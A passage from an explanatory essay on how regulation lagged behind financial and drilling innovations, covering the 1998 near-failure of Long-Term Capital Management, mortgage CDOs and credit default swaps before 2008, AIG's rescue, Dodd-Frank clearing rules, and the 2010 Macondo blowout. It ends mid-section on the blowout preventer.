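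*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reported that the fund earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but kept its positions about as large as before. By August 31, 1998, it held more than $125 billion in assets. Its leverage was more than 25 to 1 even against its January capital of $4.8 billion, so a 4% loss on its assets would have wiped out that capital. It also had swaps with a notional value above $750 billion. Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and is usually far larger than what they can lose.

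LTCM's managers said the fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 with no borrowed money. They relied on models fitted to calmer years, which implied that losses in different markets would rarely coincide and that the fund could reduce its positions quickly. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. LTCM had spread its money across markets but had made much the same bet in all of them, that price gaps would narrow. After Russia's default, those gaps widened in many countries at once.

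LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving it with $2.3 billion and raising its leverage to about 54 to 1. It could not shrink its positions without moving prices against itself. By September 21 it was at risk of defaulting within two days. On September 23, fourteen of the firms that traded with LTCM agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution, but all the money came from the firms.

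Because LTCM was rescued, the effects of a default can only be estimated. LTCM calculated that its 17 largest trading partners would have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. The Working Group worried more about the forced sales that would have followed in markets where buyers were already scarce. But *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, a Congressional Research Service report, noted that economists disagreed about whether systemic risk, the danger that one failure sets off others, exists.

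The Brady task force had described the general danger, the illusion of liquidity, ten years earlier, but LTCM's creditors lacked information about this particular fund. LTCM had about fifty derivatives counterparties and 75 lenders who took securities as collateral, and each saw mainly its own trades. They accepted uninformative accounts because LTCM's partners had impressive reputations and the business was profitable. The creditors could have found out more by asking, and by refusing to trade if they got no answer.

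Regulators also had incomplete information. LTCM's filings with the CFTC showed high leverage. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the SEC and the CFTC had limited means of spotting the kind of systemic risk the fund posed. The Working Group recommended that hedge funds publish more information and that their creditors manage risk better, but it did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly.

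### Born's inquiry

Four months before the LTCM rescue, Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, had asked whether over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules. The General Accounting Office had already warned Congress in 1994 that gaps in the oversight of derivatives dealers could endanger the financial system.

On May 7, 1998, Born's agency, the CFTC, issued a "concept release", which invites comments before an agency decides whether to propose rules. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), put the notional value of outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The agency estimated their market value at about $860 billion. It also cited a General Accounting Office count of 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. Its questions covered clearing, capital, record-keeping, reporting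 and sales practices. The agency wrote that it had no preconceived result in mind, that existing exemptions would stay in force and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

The same day, the other three members of the Working Group (Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt) issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns".

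The best argument against CFTC regulation of swaps was that it could put existing contracts in doubt. American law required futures to trade on an exchange, so a court could refuse to enforce a private contract that it judged to be a future. In 1993 the CFTC had exempted qualifying swaps from most of the law, which let the market grow without settling whether swaps were futures. The SEC argued that the CFTC could regulate swaps only by concluding that they were futures or commodity options. A company losing money on a swap might then ask a court to cancel it.

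The 1993 exemption gave swaps only partial legal protection. Congress had not let the CFTC waive a separate set of restrictions on futures based on securities, so a swap tied to share prices could be illegal if a court decided it was a future. The agency's assurance that nothing had changed would not bind a judge. The market was so large that even a small chance of losing such a case was serious.

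In opposing the release, the Treasury Department also quoted the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the dealers' trade group, as saying that earlier legal worries had driven much of the American swap business abroad. InvestmentNews reported that Jim Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee, complained that the release "had the distinct flavor" of costly new regulation and that the CFTC knew less about finance than the agencies opposing it. Securities firms, which earned money from the market, also opposed the release in the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

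Congress could have removed the legal uncertainty by declaring existing swaps enforceable while still letting an agency write rules for new ones. Born's opponents also wanted to block new rules. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes a June 1998 email in which a White House budget analyst described draft legislation to bar the CFTC from any rulemaking until after fiscal year 2000. In July, Born told the House Banking Committee that such a bill would prevent her agency from acting even in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

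The CFTC had extended its deadline for comments to October 13, so the comment period was still open when LTCM nearly failed. Even after the rescue, Congress barred the agency in October 1998 from issuing new swap rules until the end of March 1999. Born left office in June 1999. That November the Working Group, including her successor, recommended excluding most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority.

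Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000. The act made such contracts legally secure and prevented the SEC from regulating swaps based on securities, except to police fraud and similar abuses. It covered credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. These were then a small part of the market.

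Born's inquiry could not have saved LTCM, because no rule could have taken effect between May and September 1998. The Working Group later found that nobody could see the fund's total exposure, a weakness that reporting requirements would have addressed. But regulators already had some evidence of LTCM's leverage and did not act on it, so more reports might not have been enough.

### What people knew

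The exchanges did not adopt circuit breakers until after the crash of October 1987 because hardly anyone had known how much the portfolio insurers would try to sell at once. When investors buy real puts, the price of puts rises, and everyone can see that many people want protection. When a fund plans to copy a put instead, nobody can see that demand until the fund starts selling. The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument in a working paper in August 1987, about two months before the crash. The exchanges had little time to act on it, and they had circuit breakers within a year after the crash.

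By 1998 officials knew that the market for privately traded derivatives was huge and growing, that its users had suffered large losses and that nobody had a full view of it. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt disagreed with Born about the remedy. They had a serious legal argument, so it would be unfair to attribute their position to lobbying alone. But they also trusted sophisticated firms to police one another. In April 1999 their own Working Group found that some of the world's most sophisticated firms had failed to restrain LTCM, yet seven months later it recommended a law that relied on the same kind of restraint.

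The dates for the two technologies are:

| | Portfolio insurance | Over-the-counter derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| First large-scale use | 1987 | By 1989, when the CFTC first issued a policy on swaps |
| First credible warning | August 1987, from Grossman | 1994, from the General Accounting Office |
| First disaster | October 19, 1987 | September 1998, when LTCM nearly failed |
| First binding rule | October 1988, circuit breakers | No general rules by 2000; the Dodd-Frank Act required them in 2010 |
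| Measured fall in harm | None that anyone can credit to the rule, since crashes of this size are so rare | None by 2000 |

The adaptation lag for portfolio insurance has no firm end date, although the first rule came about a year after the 1987 crash. For over-the-counter derivatives, the lag had lasted at least eleven years by 2000, and from 1998 its main cause was a decision to overrule the warnings.

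## Mortgage securities and credit default swaps before 2008

In 2000, Congress exempted credit default swaps from regulation, along with most other private derivatives. By 2008, firms had used the swaps to guarantee a newer product, securities that banks built from risky home loans and that looked almost free of risk. Banks had sold claims on pools of mortgages for decades, but after 2001 they also began pooling the weaker claims and dividing them again on a large scale. When house prices fell across the United States, the repackaged securities failed together. The losses crippled several large banks and would have bankrupted the insurance company American International Group (AIG) without a government rescue.

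### Safe claims on risky debts

A bank can make safe securities out of risky debts by pooling the debts and selling ranked claims, called tranches, on the money the debts bring in. The senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones have lost everything. The general name for such a security is collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. The bank sells two claims on the pair. The junior claim pays $1 only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, and pooling has achieved nothing. In general, if each bond defaults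 with probability p and the correlation between the two defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

When p is 10%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's probability of loss from 1% to 2.8%. The expected loss on the pair stays the same, but more of it falls on the senior investor, who paid more for a safer claim.

If three bonds, again assumed to default independently, back three claims, the claims fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is now in claims safer than the bonds. A bank can also reuse the claims that cautious investors don't want. The junior claim on two bonds fails 19% of the time, but if the bank pools two such claims from different pairs of bonds and divides the pool again, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time. Traders call a CDO built from tranches of other CDOs a "CDO-squared".

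Rating agencies graded these securities on the same scale as corporate bonds, which opened the market to investors whose rules allowed only highly rated debt. About 60% of structured products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products.

### How repackaging multiplies an error

Coval and colleagues tested how much these ratings depended on the estimates behind them by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a defaulting bond paid half its value. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and none between pools. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6%, the middle tranche, called the mezzanine, took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches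 into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points.

The table gives the ratings the tranches would deserve if the true chance of default were higher than 5%. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | 5% (as assumed) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale |
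| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If the chance of default doubles from 5% to 10%, the mezzanine tranche of an ordinary CDO loses 8% of its expected payoff, while the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared, initially rated AAA, loses 50%. If the correlation between defaults is 0.6 instead of the assumed 0.2, the same CDO-squared tranche loses a quarter of its expected payoff. The top tranche's rating could be deceptive, because it stays at AAA when the chance of default doubles and then falls to B after another small increase.

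Mortgage CDOs were built in much the same way as these simulated bonds, which did not represent any particular market. The CDOs were usually made from tranches of earlier mortgage securities, so they were a second round of repackaging. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Over roughly the same period, annual lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit was too weak for the government-sponsored mortgage agencies, grew from $96.8 billion to about $600 billion.

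Ratings also didn't show when losses were likely to come. A catastrophe bond, which fails if a hurricane strikes, is about as likely to fail in good times as in bad. Pooling loans averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so a senior tranche fails mainly in a severe slump, when investors can least afford the loss. Investors should therefore demand a higher return on it than on a corporate bond with the same rating. Coval and colleagues found that senior tranches paid far too little for this risk.

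### What the Gaussian copula computes

Pricing a tranche requires the probability of every combination of defaults in the pool. The best-known way to calculate these probabilities comes from David Li, who had trained in actuarial science in Canada. His former colleague Jacques Carriere had helped to price annuities for married couples, where the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. That work used a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. In *On Default Correlation*, Li (1999) applied copulas to companies, treating a default like a death.

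The calculation starts with a curve for each company, F(t), which gives the probability that it has defaulted by time t. Li took these curves from the current market prices of the company's debt, since investors pay less for a bond they expect to fail. The Gaussian copula then converts each probability into a point on the bell curve. A 10% chance of default becomes −1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below −1.28 a tenth of the time. Finally, the formula gives each company a hidden normal variable, lets these variables be correlated, and counts a company as defaulting if its variable falls below its point. For n companies with default times T₁ to Tₙ:

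Pr(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, Tₙ ≤ tₙ) = Φₙ(Φ⁻¹(F₁(t₁)), …, Φ⁻¹(Fₙ(tₙ)); Σ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the bell curve, Σ is the table of correlations between the hidden variables, and Φₙ is the probability that all n variables fall below their points. If two companies each have a 10% chance of default, the formula gives a 1% chance that both default when the correlation is zero, about 2.2% when it is 0.3, and about 7% when it is 0.9.

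The default curves contain no information about the correlations, so users had to get them elsewhere. In an interview in *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome* (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018), Li recalled that his team had used a method based on companies' share prices, which mortgage pools don't have.

A 2009 magazine article made Li's formula famous as the one that killed Wall Street. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces the family of models back to work by the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek between 1987 and 1991. The rating agencies mostly used these older versions, which cover a single period, and had only partly moved to Li's by the time of the crisis. The agencies' inputs did more damage than their choice of formula. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) describes how one group at an agency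 rated the mortgage securities and another then rated the CDO built from them. The second group had almost no data on how often such securities failed together, so it relied on judgment. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry.

The default records also covered little, because subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s and had been through one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. A borrower who falls behind while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan. Once the house is worth less than the debt, selling no longer repays the loan, and if prices fall everywhere, borrowers everywhere are stuck at the same time. The records included no nationwide fall in prices. Later borrowers were also weaker than earlier ones, with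 larger loans relative to the price of the house and less proof of income.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that the people who built CDOs had expected losses in one region to be offset by sound loans in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever subprime loans were common. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

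### What the model's users knew

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people in this market, including 29 "quants", the mathematicians who build banks' pricing models. Eight of the quants spoke to them before the summer of 2007. These early interviews are more reliable than later ones, since people interviewed after a crisis may claim doubts they didn't have. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical. Even the fifth, a junior hedge fund employee, said it underestimated extreme events.

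Their main complaint was that the model could not match market prices with a single correlation. It assumed that a pool of debts had one correlation, whichever tranche a trader was pricing, but traders had to enter a higher number for the safest tranche than for the mezzanine. One quant called the model "an elaborate interpolation", meaning that it only filled gaps between known prices. In May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk, on some days the standard version could not match market prices with any correlation.

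They kept using the model partly because of how banks paid their traders. A deal might last ten years, but a trader wanted the expected profit credited on the first day, in time for that year's bonus. Accountants would allow this only if the valuation came from a model that the rest of the market used. If a quant had used a better model, his trades would have been marked as losses until everyone else adopted it. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard, and the bank adopted it internally a year later because its competitors had.

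The interviews don't show that the banks knew their mortgage CDOs were dangerous. These quants worked mainly on CDOs made from corporate debt, which lost billions of dollars but not enough to sink a large bank. Other departments built the mortgage CDOs, often with little modeling beyond a check that the deal would get the desired rating. One firm that managed mortgage CDOs had not used a correlation model of its own, and a senior figure there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which model it had used.

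Li himself came closer to the real problem after he moved to mortgage modeling a few years before the crisis. His team found that new subprime loans were defaulting at three to five times the rate of older ones, or more. He told Puccetti and Scherer that if that continued, securities trading near full price were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar. The finding stayed within a small group, and he remarked that having the best modelers did not mean their message reached the top. He was speaking a decade later, so his memory may not be fully reliable.

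### AIG and the swaps

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular premium, as with insurance, but does not have to own the bond or tranche that the seller guarantees. After 2000, insurance regulators could not require the seller to hold reserves.

AIG's financial products unit, based largely in London, sold swaps on "super-senior" tranches, which ranked above even the AAA ones. At the height of the boom it had guaranteed $79 billion of them, according to a commission figure reported by HousingWire. Goldman Sachs held $21 billion of the swaps. AIG expected to collect premiums and almost never pay. But the contracts required it to hand over cash or securities as collateral if the guaranteed tranche lost market value or a rating agency downgraded AIG. It could therefore run out of cash before any of the tranches had defaulted.

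ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), an account of the commission's findings, dates the first serious demand for collateral to July 2007, when Goldman asked AIG for almost $2 billion. By August 2008 AIG had large losses on the swaps, and the rating agencies were warning of a downgrade that would trigger further demands. AIG was also losing money in a separate business that lent out securities and invested the cash it received for them. On September 16 the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80% in the company. Later that year, according to the GAO, the New York Fed financed a vehicle that bought the failing CDOs from AIG's trading partners, who agreed in return to cancel their swaps.

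AIG executives told the commission that by 2005 they were increasingly worried about how much the company had guaranteed and how many of the underlying mortgages were subprime. But AIG sold another $36 billion of swaps that year. Between September 2005 and July 2006 it completed 37 deals, including one on a CDO whose assets were 93% subprime.

The commission's majority put much of the blame on deregulation. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) summarizes the majority's argument that if states had been able to treat the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have signed contracts that required collateral. Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three Republicans complained that the majority had listed bad events without separating the essential causes from the minor ones. The fourth, Peter Wallison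 of the American Enterprise Institute, blamed decades of government policy to expand homeownership. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), he wrote that the commission had never found evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis.

Wallison has a point, because swaps did not make anyone default on a mortgage. MacKenzie and Spears cite losses on mortgage CDOs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch, $22 billion at UBS and $33 billion at AIG, which show that a bank could be ruined without selling guarantees as AIG did. But swaps made it possible to build "synthetic" CDOs, which copied the gains and losses of mortgage securities without containing any mortgages, so investors could bet many times on the same loans. One side's loss on a swap is the other side's gain, so the system as a whole loses nothing as long as the loser can pay, but AIG could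 not pay in September 2008.

### Neglected risks and untested innovations

Economists have since proposed two explanations for why so many professionals bought or kept such securities. The first comes from Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). Their argument has five steps:

1. Investors want safe income, and there are not enough traditional safe assets, such as government bonds, to satisfy them.
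2. Investors picture the likeliest futures and leave out an unlikely one, such as a national fall in house prices.
3. Banks design securities that pay in full in every future the investors have in mind. These look like government bonds but pay slightly more.
4. Since nobody demands compensation for the future they have left out, banks sell too many of the securities.
5. News then brings that future to mind. Investors rush back to government bonds, and prices collapse because few people want to own what the rest are selling.

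The collapse can happen without borrowed money, although borrowing makes it worse. It can also happen without fraud, because the banks may have overlooked the same risk as their customers.

In the second theory, by Biais, Rochet and Woolley (2015), in *Dynamics of Innovation and Risk*, nobody forgets anything. An innovation is either strong or weak, and everyone knows that a weak one is more likely to suffer a damaging shock, but no one knows which kind it is. Let π be the probability people give to its being strong, a the chance that a strong innovation gets through a year without a shock, and b the smaller chance that a weak one does. After a year without a shock, the probability rises to:

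aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π))

Suppose a strong innovation has a 1% chance of a shock each year and a weak one has a 10% chance, and people start out thinking an innovation is equally likely to be either. Reasoning correctly from the evidence they have, they would put the chance that it is strong at about 72% after ten years without a shock and 87% after twenty.

Confidence weakens precautions. Managers can pay to examine what they buy, but this helps only if a shock arrives. At first, only managers who can do it cheaply enter the market, and they do it thoroughly. As the risk seems to shrink, managers who skip the work and rely on ratings can also profit, so they enter too. They speed up growth and lower the average standard of care. As a result, a shock would do more damage, even though everyone thinks one is less likely. If investors can't observe how careful a manager is, too many careless ones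 enter, and they earn more than they contribute.

The theories lead to different predictions. If people neglected the risk, prices should contain no compensation for it, even well-informed insiders should hold the securities, and modest bad news should set off a rush to sell. Biais and colleagues predict that standards fall fastest when the market grows fastest, that longer booms end in bigger losses, and that careful firms lose much less than careless ones. A third possibility is that people understood the danger but were paid to ignore it, in which case they would have sold the securities to others and protected their own money.

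There is good evidence of bad incentives. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimization software to find the highest-yielding assets, usually the riskiest, that would still earn a AAA rating. First-day profits rewarded traders for deals that might fail years later. But Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept huge amounts of super-senior tranches, which suggests they didn't know the tranches were bad. That evidence is limited, because the commission also found that the banks were forced to keep some of them, and because traders can get rich from a deal that loses their bank money.

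Employees' own home purchases are a cleaner test of whether they expected a crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, compared the purchases of mid-level managers in mortgage securitization with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housing. During the boom, the managers bought more second homes and larger homes, and did worse on them than the comparison groups. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold or waited to buy.

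An August 2005 Lehman Brothers analysis, reproduced in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008) by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, suggests, however, that people had not simply forgotten the risk. The bank considered a scenario in which house prices fell 5% a year for three years. Its analysts gave this a 5% probability and expected it to cause losses of about 17% on a pool of subprime loans. That they considered the scenario but thought it unlikely fits the theory of growing confidence. But that theory also assumes people update their beliefs when bad news arrives, and the securities stayed near full price while Li's team was recording far higher default rates. Those prices and the low returns on senior tranches fit neglect better.

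Growing confidence and bad incentives explain the fall in lending standards during rapid growth about equally well, so that fall doesn't show which was responsible. Most plausibly, many people in the business sincerely thought a national crash was very unlikely, and their pay gave them little reason to check. Goldman Sachs may be an exception that supports this reading, since it estimated default risk from market prices instead of historical records and began to bet against subprime mortgages in late 2006.

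According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, supervisors recognized by 2005 that collateralized debt obligations and credit default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but they concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

### Clearing and margin after 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, reversing most of the exemption of 2000. The Act requires dealers to report their swaps to central databases, send standardized swaps through a clearinghouse, and collect collateral on the rest.

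A clearinghouse becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Each side pays a deposit, called initial margin, and then pays for any fall in the value of its position, usually every day. AIG's trading partners had generally not asked it for a deposit because it had a AAA rating. If AIG had needed to put up a deposit for every swap, guaranteeing $79 billion of tranches would have looked expensive from the beginning. But a clearinghouse would probably have refused AIG's swaps, because each covered an unusual security with no reliable daily price. The margin rule for uncleared swaps therefore matters most for a future AIG.

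The rules on clearing and margin for swaps took years to put in place after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFTC made clearing compulsory for common interest-rate swaps and credit default swap indexes from March 2013. International regulators agreed on margin standards for uncleared swaps the same year. The initial-margin requirement took effect for the largest dealers in September 2016 and, after several postponements, for the smallest firms it covers in September 2022, twelve years after the act and fourteen after the rescue of AIG.

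Clearinghouses handled about a quarter of outstanding credit default swaps, by notional value, at the end of 2013 and 55% at the end of 2017, according to Bank for International Settlements statistics. For interest-rate derivatives, by far the largest group, the share was about three-quarters by then. Most currency derivatives were still not cleared. The market for credit default swaps also shrank, from about $60 trillion in notional value at the end of 2007 to less than $10 trillion a decade later, though part of the drop came from dealers canceling offsetting contracts.

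Some of the risk moved to clearinghouses, which now hold so much of the market that the failure of one could be worse than the failure of a dealer. In March 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm, collapsed after using swaps to make very large bets on a few shares. Each of its banks saw mainly its own trades with the firm, as LTCM's lenders had in 1998, and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The SEC's reporting requirement for swaps of this type took effect only that November. Lending has also shifted to private credit funds and other firms that face lighter rules than banks. The International Monetary Fund warned in its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report* that banks were lending heavily to such firms, so the firms' losses could reach the banks.

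### The five dates

1. First large-scale use: 2001, when banks began to issue mortgage CDOs in quantity.
2. First credible warning: 2005, from bank supervisors and from executives inside AIG. The 1994 warning about derivatives dealers was more general.
3. First disaster: September 2008, when AIG nearly failed, although heavy losses on mortgage CDOs had begun in 2007.
4. First binding rule: 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, with compulsory clearing from March 2013.
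5. Measured fall in harm: none that anyone can clearly credit to the rules. New issues of structured securities dropped from about $100 billion a quarter at their peak to less than $5 billion in early 2008, because buyers had fled two years before the act.

Twelve years passed between the large-scale use of credit default swaps and the first compulsory clearing, though the adaptation lag has no firm end date. Ignorance explains much of what happened with mortgage securities, since the available records contained no national fall in house prices and even people who considered one thought it unlikely. It explains much less about the swaps, because officials had known since LTCM that private derivatives could hide enormous exposures. They had chosen not to require the reports that would have revealed AIG's exposures or the deposits that would have limited them.

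## Deepwater drilling and the Macondo blowout of 2010

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas rushed up from BP's Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana, and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was finishing the well. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Rogoff had paired the spill with the financial crisis as a case of technology too complex for anyone to understand. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate the spill, reached a different conclusion in its 2011 report. The chapter *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* traced most of the errors to "a failure of management" and concluded that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

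### The move into deep water

Oil companies usually define deep water as more than 1,000 feet. In 1988 Shell installed a platform called Bullwinkle in 1,353 feet of water in the Gulf, which was about the economic limit for a structure standing on the seabed. Floating platforms then let companies produce oil in much deeper water. Shell's Auger platform began producing in 1994 in nearly 2,900 feet of water, and its Perdido platform in March 2010 in about 8,000 feet. Deepwater wells supplied about 6% of the Gulf's oil in 1985, more than half by 2000 and about 80% in 2009.

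Deepwater wells are expensive, but a good one produces far more oil than a typical well near shore. Congress also encouraged deepwater drilling with a 1995 law that exempted many new deepwater leases from some of the royalties companies normally pay on federal oil. The government was therefore helping the technology spread faster while it was also responsible for making it safe.

### What changes with depth

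A drilling crew controls a well by filling it with mud, a dense fluid whose weight pushes back against the oil and gas in the rock. The pressure of a column of mud, in pounds per square inch, is approximately:

P = 0.052 × W × D

Here W is the mud's weight in pounds per gallon and D is the depth in feet. P has to stay above the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the rock, and below the fracture pressure, at which the rock cracks and the mud leaks away. If P drops below the pore pressure, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick.

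The gap between these limits tends to be narrow in deep water. Rock resists cracking partly because of the weight pressing down on it, and seawater weighs less than half as much as rock. At Macondo, almost 5,000 of the 18,000 feet above the oil were water. On April 9 the mud cracked the rock at 18,193 feet below sea level, and the crew had to plug the fractures with 172 barrels of thick fluid. The National Commission reports that BP's engineers needed mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the oil, but that pumping it around the well while drilling would raise its effective weight to nearly 14.5. By the formula, those weights produce pressures of about 13,200 and 13,700 pounds per square inch, a difference of less than 4%. BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet, short of its target of 20,200.

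Depth also puts the safety equipment beyond the reach of divers. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves that can close off a well in an emergency, sat on the seabed a mile below the rig, so crews used remotely operated vehicles. A long pipe called a riser connected the preventer to the rig. Once gas enters the riser, it expands as it rises, and the preventer can no longer hold it back. The crew therefore has to notice early that oil or gas is flowing into the well.

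### The cement

BP next had to line the bottom of the well with steel casing and have its contractor, Halliburton, seal the space around it with cement. Computer models first suggested that BP's preferred design, a single long string of casing, would be hard to cement reliably. The engineers switched to a shorter liner, met resistance within the company, and switched back after an in-house expert corrected some of the modeling inputs.

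The casing has to hang in the middle of the hole. If it leans to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and leaves channels of mud in the narrower one, and gas can later escape through those channels. Devices called centralizers keep the casing centered. BP's original design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type. On April 15 a Halliburton engineer, Jesse Gagliano, calculated that six were too few, and BP flew in 15 more.

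BP then used only the original six. John Guide, who led the well team, objected that the new centralizers had loose parts that could come off in the well, and that installing them would take ten hours. The rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day, so the delay would have cost about $400,000. A colleague wrote that the team would "probably be fine" without the new centralizers. Guide's concern about loose parts was legitimate, and the missing centralizers may not have caused the cement to fail. But he overruled a specific warning without formally comparing the risks.

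The cement mixture was also doubtful. Halliburton had injected nitrogen to make it light enough not to crack the rock, and the resulting foam can collapse before it sets. Halliburton's laboratory tests in February and April had suggested that mixtures much like this one were unstable. Chevron tested the recipe for the commission after the accident and could not make a stable foam from it.

The crew finished pumping the cement soon after midnight on April 20. All the expected mud came back to the rig. BP took this as a sign of success and sent home a team that could have checked the cement with acoustic instruments. But the returning mud showed only that the cement had not leaked into the rock, not that it had sealed the well.

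### The pressure test

BP planned to leave the well closed until another crew came to produce from it. Before leaving, the Deepwater Horizon's crew had to replace the mud in the top 8,367 feet with seawater, which would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,300 pounds per square inch. The cement would then have to hold back the oil.

In a negative-pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure in a well to check whether it is sealed. In a sealed well, the pressure in the drill pipe should stay at zero after the crew bleeds it off. At Macondo it repeatedly rose again, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then opened the kill line, a thinner pipe that led to the same part of the well, and nothing flowed from it for thirty minutes.

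The two pipes were connected to the same fluid and should have shown the same pressure, so one of the readings was misleading. Someone on the rig suggested a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud higher up was pressing on the fluid in the drill pipe. The crew and BP's supervisors accepted this explanation and, at about 8 p.m., decided that the well had passed the test. Experts later found that the effect could not account for the reading.

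Federal rules did not require a negative-pressure test or explain how to interpret one, according to the commission's report, quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011). The rules on testing cement were similarly minimal.

### The explosion

Soon after 8 p.m. the crew began replacing the heavy mud with light seawater, which should have lowered the drill-pipe pressure. From about 9 p.m. the pressure rose instead, while the pumps ran at a steady rate. When the crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 to inspect the returning fluid, the pressure rose by almost 250 pounds per square inch in less than six minutes. The crew was also moving fluid between tanks, which made it harder to see that more was coming out of the well than going in. At about 9:30 the crew noticed an odd difference in pressure, shut off the pumps to investigate and tried to bleed off the pressure in the drill pipe.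 But they did not recognize that oil and gas were entering the well until mud poured onto the rig floor at about 9:40.

By then gas was in the riser. The crew closed one of the preventer's seals and sent the flow into a separator, although they could have sent it overboard. The separator was designed for small amounts of gas and released the flow above the deck. The gas ignited at about 9:49. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* lists 17 people seriously injured in addition to the 11 killed. The rig sank two days later.

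Four months before the blowout, Transocean, which owned the rig, had a very similar scare in the North Sea. One of its crews accepted the result of a pressure test, stopped watching the well closely while replacing mud with seawater, and nearly lost control. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident, but it apparently never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Fitzsimmons, in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, calls it "eerily similar" and criticizes Britain's Health and Safety Executive because eight months passed before the incident became public.

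### Why the blowout preventer failed

The blowout preventer's last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic system should have closed the blades when the rig lost power and communication with the equipment on the seabed.

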